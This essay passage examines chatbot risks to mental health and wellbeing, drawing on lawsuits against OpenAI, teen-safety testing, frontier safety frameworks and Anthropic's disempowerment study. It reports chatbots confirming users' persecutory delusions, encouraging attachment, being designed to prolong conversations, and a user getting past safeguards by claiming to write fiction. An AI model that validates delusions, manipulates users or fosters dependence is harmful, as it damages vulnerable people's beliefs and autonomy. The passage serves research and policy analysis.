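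OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that Adam had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, that he sought information elsewhere, that he broke the terms of service, and that he got around safeguards by claiming to be writing about a fictional character. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Either side could cite that count, because it is evidence both that the safeguard kept working and that OpenAI's software detected danger many times and continued the conversation.

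The case was one of several. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) says that the court had recently brought a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. A trial could make those circumstances public, along with internal documents about the product's design. A confidential settlement would compensate a family, but other users and regulators would learn little from it.

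### Parental controls and other company safeguards

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. In January 2026 the company said it would automatically place users in an under-18 version when its software predicted that they were minors. The following month it announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify when they may need support. Very isolated users may benefit least, since they may have nobody to choose. In August 2026 OpenAI combined many of its protections for minors in ChatGPT for Teens, which includes settings, classifiers and reminders for users aged 13 to 17.

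Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, published a detailed outside test of these protections, *ChatGPT for Teens*, in October 2026. The group ran more than 4,000 prompts on accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, roughly half before the August launch and half after. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

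ChatGPT generally passed the part of the test that resembles content safety. It did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and it refused explicit sexual roleplay. Clinicians who reviewed its replies judged much of the advice sound. In one sequence about disordered eating, ChatGPT declined to set a minimum number of calories, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly urged the girl to tell her mother and see a doctor.

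It did less well at connecting teenagers with help. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Common Sense Media compared the replies to those prompts before and after the launch:

| Share of replies that... | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
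| offered a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to speak to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Averages conceal large differences between conditions. On prompts about depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering any resource stayed at 88%. Before the launch, almost every reply to a crisis prompt included a follow-up question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. With the new version, only 13% of replies to these prompts included one. Such questions can keep a distressed person talking to a chatbot, but a clinician would ask many of them too.

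The comparison can't prove that ChatGPT for Teens caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Common Sense Media acknowledges this, and that it did not calculate how closely its scorers agreed. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its own larger dataset shows more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be correct, because real teenagers write differently from testers and a rise in total referrals could include many unnecessary ones. In the test, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one.

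The sharpest dispute is over alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen accounts with no chat history, linked each to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. In separate tests lasting weeks, two accounts triggered four alerts in total. Common Sense Media concluded that the system responds to a long history of worrying conversations and may miss a first disclosure.

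OpenAI answered that parents cannot receive alerts until about three hours after the accounts are linked, and that most of the testing may have taken place before then. This would explain why only the older accounts produced alerts. But according to Common Sense Media, some of the new accounts still produced no alerts after three hours, though it did not report how many. OpenAI added the waiting period to its help page only after reviewing a draft of the findings, so parents who had just set up the controls could reasonably have thought the alerts were already working.

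Even an alert sent promptly has risks. One of the invented teenagers in the test lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. A message to the linked parent could put her in more danger.

ChatGPT's age prediction failed throughout a seven-day test. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle school and puberty, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched to the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately uses several signals, can take up to two weeks to decide, and gives users some extra protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to establish that the system would never have worked, but it did show that a child could spend a week without the full protections after telling ChatGPT their age. SB 243's special duties towards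 minors apply only if the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, so a court might have to decide whether a chatbot's acknowledgement counts as the company's knowledge.

Common Sense Media saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread close to 400 prompts across several chats over three hours saw none. SB 243 requires reminders for "continuing" interactions but doesn't define the word, so an operator might argue that opening a new chat restarts the timer.

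Other companies' chatbots have these problems too. Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI the previous November. It found that all four had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide but still failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people consistently. The research on safeguards is also thin. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 empirical studies of children and AI and found that, for most of the risks, researchers had proposed countermeasures but had built few of them and evaluated even fewer. Evaluations often measured technical performance, such as a classifier's accuracy, without checking whether children were any safer. The October test has the same limitation, since it can show whether an alert arrives but not whether it helps.

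### Slow harm and late remedies

Common Sense Media also tried 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT acknowledged the concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It had written the same sentence before the launch. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely did so when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

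The laws do little about attachment that builds up slowly, especially when the user is an adult. The man in the earlier invented conversation, who gradually withdrew from his sister and colleagues, knew that he was talking to a machine and never mentioned suicide, so California's SB 243 would do almost nothing for him and New York's reminder would only repeat what he already knew. A European regulator could use Article 5 only if it found both a manipulative technique and significant harm. If he sued for negligence, he would have to prove an injury, and a court is unlikely to count muting a family group chat as one. Only the Chinese draft would require the provider to look for growing dependence.

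Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to make its product safer. But this works badly for injuries that take months to develop and that a plaintiff can't easily trace to the product, since the company may never have to pay for them. California's SB 1119 reduces the delay by requiring a yearly assessment of risks to children, whether or not anyone has been hurt. For adults, neither California law requires a company to check for emotional dependence before it releases a new model.

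## The case for placing them under manipulation and loss of autonomy

Several frontier frameworks already have a category, harmful manipulation, that might require such a check for adults. It covers the use of AI to distort what people believe or do. Some people would place wellbeing risks there, or under the broader heading of human autonomy, and see no need for a new category. On this view, a woman who can't stop talking to a chatbot and a man whom a chatbot has convinced that his neighbours are spying on him share a problem, because each has lost some control over their own mind.

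Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule. It requires values and motives that are a person's own and not the product of deception, and the freedom and ability to act on them. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding a situation, planning and regulating oneself. Emotional dependence weakens self-regulation and sycophancy can weaken understanding, so there is reason to group them as harms to autonomy, though a psychiatrist might treat them separately. This loss of a user's autonomy differs from the frontier category called loss of control, in which people lose the ability to direct a model or shut it down.

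The *International AI Safety Report*, though, separates these harms from manipulation, which it covers as a form of malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. It classes emotional dependence under "risks to human autonomy", a systemic risk like disruption of the labour market. Mental illness appears there too, as a more indirect threat to autonomy, because it can affect a person's ability to hold accurate beliefs and act on their values.

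The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept emotional dependence. This partly supports calling emotional dependence a frontier risk, though the report makes no policy recommendations and companies don't have to follow its classification.

### The wording of the manipulation categories

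Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that Google DeepMind was adding a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Version 3.0 of the framework introduced the level in September 2025, and version 3.1 kept it in April 2026. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts while interacting with people, and if this would likely cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

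The phrase about the course of interactions could cover wellbeing risks, since it allows for gradual change over a long conversation. But Google lists the level under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm, and most of the safeguards it suggests follow from that definition. They include moderating accounts, verifying users and detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). These would not help a person who breaks no rules but talks to the chatbot until three every morning, though safety training, which Google also suggests, might.

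For manipulation, Google recommends only moderately strict protection against model theft, partly because the harm develops less quickly and society can defend itself. That may be reasonable for propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigns can expose. But nobody can expose manipulation in a private conversation in the same way, and slow harm is harder for the user to notice.

Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. A wellbeing risk could fit there more easily than at the critical level, but Google has set tracked levels only for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might evade human oversight. It calls its manipulation level exploratory and says it may add tracked levels for other risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in a newsletter by staff of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the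 tracked levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google largely decides for itself whether a manipulation risk is significant, severe or neither.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can manage systemic risks under the EU AI Act. It defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at very large groups or at people whose decisions carry high stakes. This can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition specifically includes influence that works over many turns of conversation and that people can't reasonably detect.

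The Code's category is broader than Google's because it isn't limited to misuse by an outsider. The Code lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive, and the number of people who use the model, as possible sources of risk. Still, the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that somebody, or at least the model, is pursuing an aim. Unintended sycophancy is therefore a doubtful case, as it is under the AI Act's ban.

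The Code offers another basis for covering wellbeing risks. Developers must always assess four specified risks, including manipulation, and also identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's examples of what to consider include "public mental health". Neither Google's framework nor OpenAI's has anything so close to wellbeing risk.

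However, a risk counts as systemic under the Code only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Meeting the first condition depends on the weakest premise in the argument for a separate category, that the risk grows with capability. A developer could consider public mental health, conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, and not assess it further.

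The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) recommends making the manipulation category more specific by listing concrete threats to democratic processes, such as deepfake messages that discourage people from voting. Developers would find such a list easier to test against, but it would also tie the category more closely to elections and leave less room for private harms to wellbeing.

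OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, partly to comply with the Code, but the framework's definition of manipulation is narrower than the Code's. It mentions the strategic distortion of human behaviour but not of beliefs. Read literally, it would exclude the case of someone who came to believe in a conspiracy during months of conversation but never acted on it. The framework's examples are all coordinated campaigns.

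The framework also gives much less detail on how to assess manipulation than on how to assess the other risks it covers. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and sorts models into three tiers for each. It does neither for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after deployment may address these risks better than testing beforehand.

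Monitoring is sensible for influence operations, because the evidence may lie in the coordinated behaviour of many accounts. It could also suit emotional dependence, which develops over weeks. But a company that only monitors has no evaluation result that could stop a release, and it would find evidence of dependence only after some users had become dependent. OpenAI's preference for monitoring also fits poorly with the Code, which makes model evaluations part of a full risk assessment.

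The companies that signed the Code are still working out how to apply it. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a news item from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports that the signatories' taskforce discussed how to define realistic test scenarios, including manipulation through chatbots and apps. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's next meeting, on 17 July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before deployment. If the taskforce adopted a scenario about a companion chatbot, developers might start testing for some wellbeing risks without any change to the Code's text.

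### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

The best evidence for grouping these harms under autonomy comes from a study of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions.

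They give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince the person that the forest is just degraded scrubland. It might describe the forest accurately but pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest but be short of time, so they have the chatbot write their public comment and submit it even though it misstates their position.

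A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the team mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor does nothing wrong.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Software grouped descriptions of similar conversations and summarised them, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats. Anthropic published these rates for the severe level:

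| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---:|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

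In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches as proof. In others, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, sent them, and came back for the next message. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition.

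Sharma and colleagues counted remarks of this kind, and signs that someone had acted on a false belief, as evidence of actual disempowerment. They found such evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

The rates of potential disempowerment could instead be too high. Neither Claude nor the model rating it could check whether a partner really was abusive, so some of the conversations may have contained good advice. The ratings are also rough. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case could still be rated severe. The team analyzed each conversation separately, which is a serious limitation when the concern is a relationship that lasts for months.

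The team analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true.

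People who rate conversations aren't typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, the finding supports the worry that training on approval rewards the wrong thing. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training in place of human judges. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The test used 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit answers that disempower the user. Choosing the answers the model scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers, so ordinary training may not correct the problem.

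The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released more capable models shortly before then, but the rise was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The study can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence on whether more capable models are more dangerous.

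Two features of the study count against using manipulation as the heading. Google's category is about malicious users, whom the team excluded. Anthropic also writes that people in these conversations "are not being passively manipulated". They ask Claude what to do or whether they are in the wrong, and it tells them. Anthropic adds that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time.

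Autonomy is a better heading, but it doesn't cover everything either. Sharma and colleagues treat attachment and dependence as "amplifying factors" rather than as disempowerment itself, along with vulnerability and a tendency to see the chatbot as an authority, because they may make disempowerment more likely. All four were associated with higher rates of it. But someone could be deeply attached to a chatbot and still not count as disempowered if they see the world accurately and act on their own values. Lost skills count only if the person needed them to judge or act well, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars does not count.

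### The link to gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover. As AI displaces people from the economy and culture, they argued, people would become less able to keep those systems in line with human values. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both that paper and the Anthropic study, which cautiously connects the two papers.

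Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete with teams of a person and an AI assistant before they compete with fully autonomous AI systems. If the people in those teams increasingly send whatever the assistant drafts, and the teams still outperform people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even though a person approved each piece of it.

Sharma and colleagues do not claim to have observed gradual disempowerment, the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is more permanent and structural than a bad conversation. They note that it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A week of chats with Claude can't show whether the economy is becoming less responsive to people. Bengio and colleagues call the idea that individual losses of autonomy could add up to wider social effects "highly speculative". Putting emotional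 dependence in a frontier framework because of gradual disempowerment would require much more evidence than this.

### Three test cases

Suppose a government uses a chatbot model to run thousands of fake accounts that discourage people in another country from voting. The manipulation categories of Google, the EU and OpenAI were all written with this kind of campaign in mind. To reach Google's critical level, the campaign would still have to cause severe harm beyond what the government could have caused without generative AI, so experiments on how well chatbots persuade people would be relevant. OpenAI would expect to catch the campaign through monitoring. The voters may never have used a chatbot themselves, and the categories are not meant to protect their wellbeing.

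Suppose a company designs its companion app to prolong conversations. When a user says he is going to bed, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely and asks one more question. This is strategic, but the strategy is the company's. Google's critical level almost certainly doesn't apply, since bedtime is not a high-stakes context and a lost hour of sleep is not severe harm. OpenAI introduces its examples with "including", so its definition might cover the app, but nothing in the examples suggests that OpenAI intended this.

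The *Code of Practice for GPAI* comes closest of the three. An app that adapts its pleas to each of several million users could be distorting behaviour in a large population through personalised targeting. The Code doesn't apply if the app runs on a modest model, but if it runs on another company's frontier model, that company would have to consider whether it is enabling the distortion.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies to AI systems whatever their capability. A recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents* includes among these techniques those that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. A company could therefore be breaking the law even if the user knows that its chatbot is making him feel guilty. A regulator would have to show significant harm, but this case fits a law on products better than it fits any frontier framework.

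The hardest case to place under manipulation is a lonely woman who talks to a neutral assistant for four hours every evening and has stopped seeing her friends. The assistant answers accurately, doesn't flatter her and never asks her to stay. None of the manipulation categories covers her case, because nobody is trying to change what she believes or does. The Code's reference to public mental health might cover it if many people were in her position and the developer accepted that the risk was specific to advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses dependence like hers but doesn't require anyone to act.

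Google or the EU could widen their manipulation categories to include her. Those categories would then cover a case with no manipulator, and safeguards such as account bans would have no target. A category for loss of autonomy would describe her situation better, but none of the three frameworks has one, so they would still need to create a new category.

Developers would also have to decide whether a user had lost her autonomy or was exercising it. If she values her friendships but keeps neglecting them, her actions don't fit her values, and an assistant that asked about her friends might help. If she has thought about it and prefers the assistant's company, the same question could become pressure to live as the developer thinks she should. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even when this is well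 intended.

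## The case that the benefits are large and the alarm premature

Sceptics argue that chatbots already help many people who have no therapist, that earlier media provoked similar fears, and that adults may decide for themselves who or what they talk to. Making wellbeing a frontier risk category could delay useful products or make them colder, and sceptics don't want to risk that before researchers know how often chatbots do harm.

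Research on the harms does not rule out this view. In August 2026 Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on how chatbots might damage mental health, and catalogued 22 types of harm. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), they called the conceptual work on harms speculative, and wrote that nobody yet knows how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how they affect users. A long list of possible harms doesn't show that many people suffer them, though the rate could turn out to be high. Some of the benefits, by contrast, have been tested in randomised trials.

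### Trials of purpose-built tools

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, reports the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. A laboratory at Dartmouth College had been developing the chatbot, Therabot, since 2019 with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. The team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and for another four weeks they could talk to it whenever they liked.

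Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot. Anxiety symptoms fell by 31% among users with generalised anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved more than people on the waiting list. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

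The percentages overstate Therabot's effect because they measure change from the start of the trial, and some people would have improved anyway. The trial also had no comparison group that spent six hours with another app, so part of the benefit could come from regular attention of any kind. Staff supervised the chatbot closely, intervening 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and correcting 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, concluded that no generative AI agent was ready to work in mental health without human oversight.

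*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a much larger, six-month trial in Mexico. The trial recruited 1,964 women with at least mild psychological distress and gave half of them access to a commercial app called Mindsurf. The app combines a mood diary and guided exercises with a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Access improved the women's mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average woman with the app did better than roughly 61% of the women without it. Half of those with access had at least moderate depression during the trial, compared with 62% of the control group.

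Several results contradict common fears. Severe depression became 27% less common, so the average does not seem to have improved while the most vulnerable women got worse. Women with access to the app felt less isolated and were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month, which suggests that the app led some of them towards human care rather than replacing it. Angelucci and colleagues asked 126 forecasters, including economists and mental health experts, to predict the results, and the experts expected less than half the improvement measured in the trial.

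There was little sign of dependence either. Only about 10% of the women were still using the app in the last week, yet most of the benefit remained. When Angelucci and colleagues gave some women six months of access instead of three, those women used the app more but gained no further benefit. A subscription company would still earn more from the extra months, so a business might not build such an app unless an employer or a health service paid for it.

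The women reported their own symptoms and knew whether they had the app, which can inflate an effect, though Angelucci and colleagues found no sign of this in several checks. They can't separate the chatbot's contribution to the gain from that of the diary and exercises. Mindsurf is also a poor stand-in for ChatGPT. The company restricts its chatbot to mental health topics, uses separate software to detect acute distress, and has professionals review a sample of conversations. The average user spent about four hours on the app in six months, as much time as the woman in the earlier example spends talking to a neutral assistant every evening.

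Other tools have had mixed results. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* (April 2026) describes a trial in which 995 distressed university students used an AI platform called Kai, attended group therapy in person or joined a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety and wellbeing had improved modestly more among Kai users than in either of the other groups. On depression, Kai users did better than the waiting list but no better than group therapy, and Kai did not help with post-traumatic stress. About 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up three months later.

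A year-long American trial of a maternal health chatbot found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes how researchers gave 400 pregnant women and new mothers from ethnic minorities either the chatbot or a monthly children's book. At the end, the two groups had almost the same anxiety and depression scores. The researchers had not selected women for distress, so many may have had few symptoms to reduce.

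Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, suggest smaller benefits than the Therabot headlines did. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. The meta-analysis found a small reduction in depressive symptoms, of 0.21 standard deviations, and no clear effect on anxiety. Under a stricter statistical method, even the effect on depression might have been zero. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months or reported much about safety.

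Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found nearly twice that effect on depression, 0.40 standard deviations, across ten trials. But eight of the ten chatbots selected prewritten replies instead of generating text. The result therefore gives little support to the claim that modern language models are good for people, and it raises the possibility that a much simpler program would do as well.

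### General chatbots and companions

Few trials have tested the chatbots that most people use. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week pilot with 147 adults. One group used a therapy app called ChatMind, another used ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used neither. The ChatGPT group talked to it three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them. Most of their conversations ran on GPT-4o, a few months before the update that made it flatter people.

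On one questionnaire, both chatbots reduced depression by nearly half a standard deviation compared with the third group. They had no significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression. ChatMind did not outperform ChatGPT. This favours the sceptics because it hints that ordinary chatbots can help without special design, but the trial was too small to establish that the two were equally good. Kuta and colleagues also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and nine scheduled conversations are very different from open-ended habitual use.

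Companion chatbots are meant for that kind of habit, and the best evidence that they help concerns loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes six studies. They include experiments that measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to a companion, in a single session and then repeatedly over a week. One experiment compared a companion with an assistant that showed no empathy, to test whether the benefit came from feeling heard.

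*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. But in another study, people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely than those who texted a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may have had no memory of earlier conversations, so the comparison somewhat favored the human peers.

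A week-long study can show that an AI companion comforts someone, but not whether that person later makes fewer friends, which is what critics worry about. Longer trials have measured this kind of harm directly, and they belong with the evidence on causation.

### People without a therapist

Sceptics think chatbots should often be compared with no treatment at all. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. Angelucci and colleagues note that Mexico has one psychiatrist for every 100,000 people, compared with 16 in the United States. According to figures collected by Kuta and colleagues, only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, and only 8% do in poorer ones. Waiting times average more than three months.

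Training more therapists would not reach everyone. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that 58% of people with clinical-level mental health problems never seek professional help. Some can't afford it, but others feel too busy, prefer to handle their problems alone or don't think they need treatment. People who would never call a clinic may still be willing to write to a chatbot.

Many people already use language models for mental health support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an American survey in which 24% of adults had done so, and another in which nearly half of people with an ongoing psychological condition had. Users often describe feeling heard. Participants in the Therabot trial wrote more at bad moments, such as the middle of the night, and Jacobson thinks they felt comfortable because a bot wouldn't judge them. Kuta and colleagues cite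 earlier research in which people disclosed more, and worried less about how they came across, when they believed they were talking to a computer.

These surveys show demand, but people also demand remedies that don't work. The harder problem for the sceptics is that someone without a therapist usually has no clinician monitoring their chatbot conversations either. The Therabot team could step in when a participant was in danger, but nobody does that for a person using ChatGPT alone. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' caution that generative AI without clinical oversight can become dangerous to people in a crisis.

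Still, a small benefit may matter a great deal to someone who would otherwise get no help. Supervision can also be inexpensive, as Mindsurf costs about a dollar per user per month, including its safety checks. The shortage of therapists is therefore a good reason to offer supervised tools, but a weaker reason to leave general chatbots as they are.

### Comic books and social media

Fears about new media have a long and rather embarrassing history. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and the US Senate held hearings on them. Decades later the researcher Carol Tilley examined Wertham's papers and found that he had manipulated some of his evidence.

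The psychologist Amy Orben describes a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". A new technology worries parents and politicians, who want answers quickly. Researchers begin almost from scratch, with little theory to guide them, and by the time they have decent evidence the public has moved on to the next technology. Sceptics see the alarm over chatbots as another example of this cycle.

Social media is the closest comparison to generative AI, and researchers still disagree about its effect on wellbeing. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Eating potatoes had a similar association. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and others objected that this average mixed social media with television, and boys with girls. When they looked at girls' social media use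 separately, they found a considerably stronger link.

Surveys like these can't establish causation, since unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. Two studies of adults came closer. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in their wellbeing. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later, and found that its arrival had worsened students' mental health. Angelucci and colleagues cite both studies when they write that social media can reduce wellbeing. But in 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and found that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

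Sceptics can fairly conclude that confident claims of a catastrophe went beyond the evidence. But the same history also shows the risk of waiting. Almost twenty years after Facebook's launch, experts were still arguing over its effects on children, the companies held much of the relevant data, and nearly every teenager had an account. A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people, which is what most worries people who study chatbots and delusions.

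A chatbot responds to the user's own beliefs in private and can agree with them for weeks, while a comic book can't answer its reader and a social media feed mostly shows what other people have posted. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence before acting, but they don't show whether the alarm about chatbots is false.

### The GPT-4o protests

In August 2025 OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the old model for paying customers, then withdrew it again in early 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described GPT-4o as a companion, a source of emotional support and a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "soulless". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked for the option to go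 back. Other users had the more ordinary complaint that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

Many of the protesters wanted a say in the decision. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. Nearly a tenth concerned users' rights and the governance of AI, including how far a company may change a model that people rely on and the stigma attached to relationships with AI. Posts about personal experience covered creative work and practical help as well as companionship, so the movement was not made up only of people mourning an AI partner.

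One argument is that adults should be free to form attachments that others find odd or unwise. People don't generally call it a disorder when an adult spends every weekend on a model railway or keeps a friend their family dislikes, unless that adult loses control or comes to harm. Sam Altman accepted part of this argument in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful to many people without mental health problems, and that the company would "treat adult users like adults".

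Sceptics also accuse researchers of treating attachment as an illness. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests reading the protests over the loss of GPT-4o as grief rather than a rational judgement about what the model could do. A person who used GPT-4o to get through a divorce might reasonably find that insulting. People grieve for things that were good for them, so grief over losing the model is not evidence that it was bad for them.

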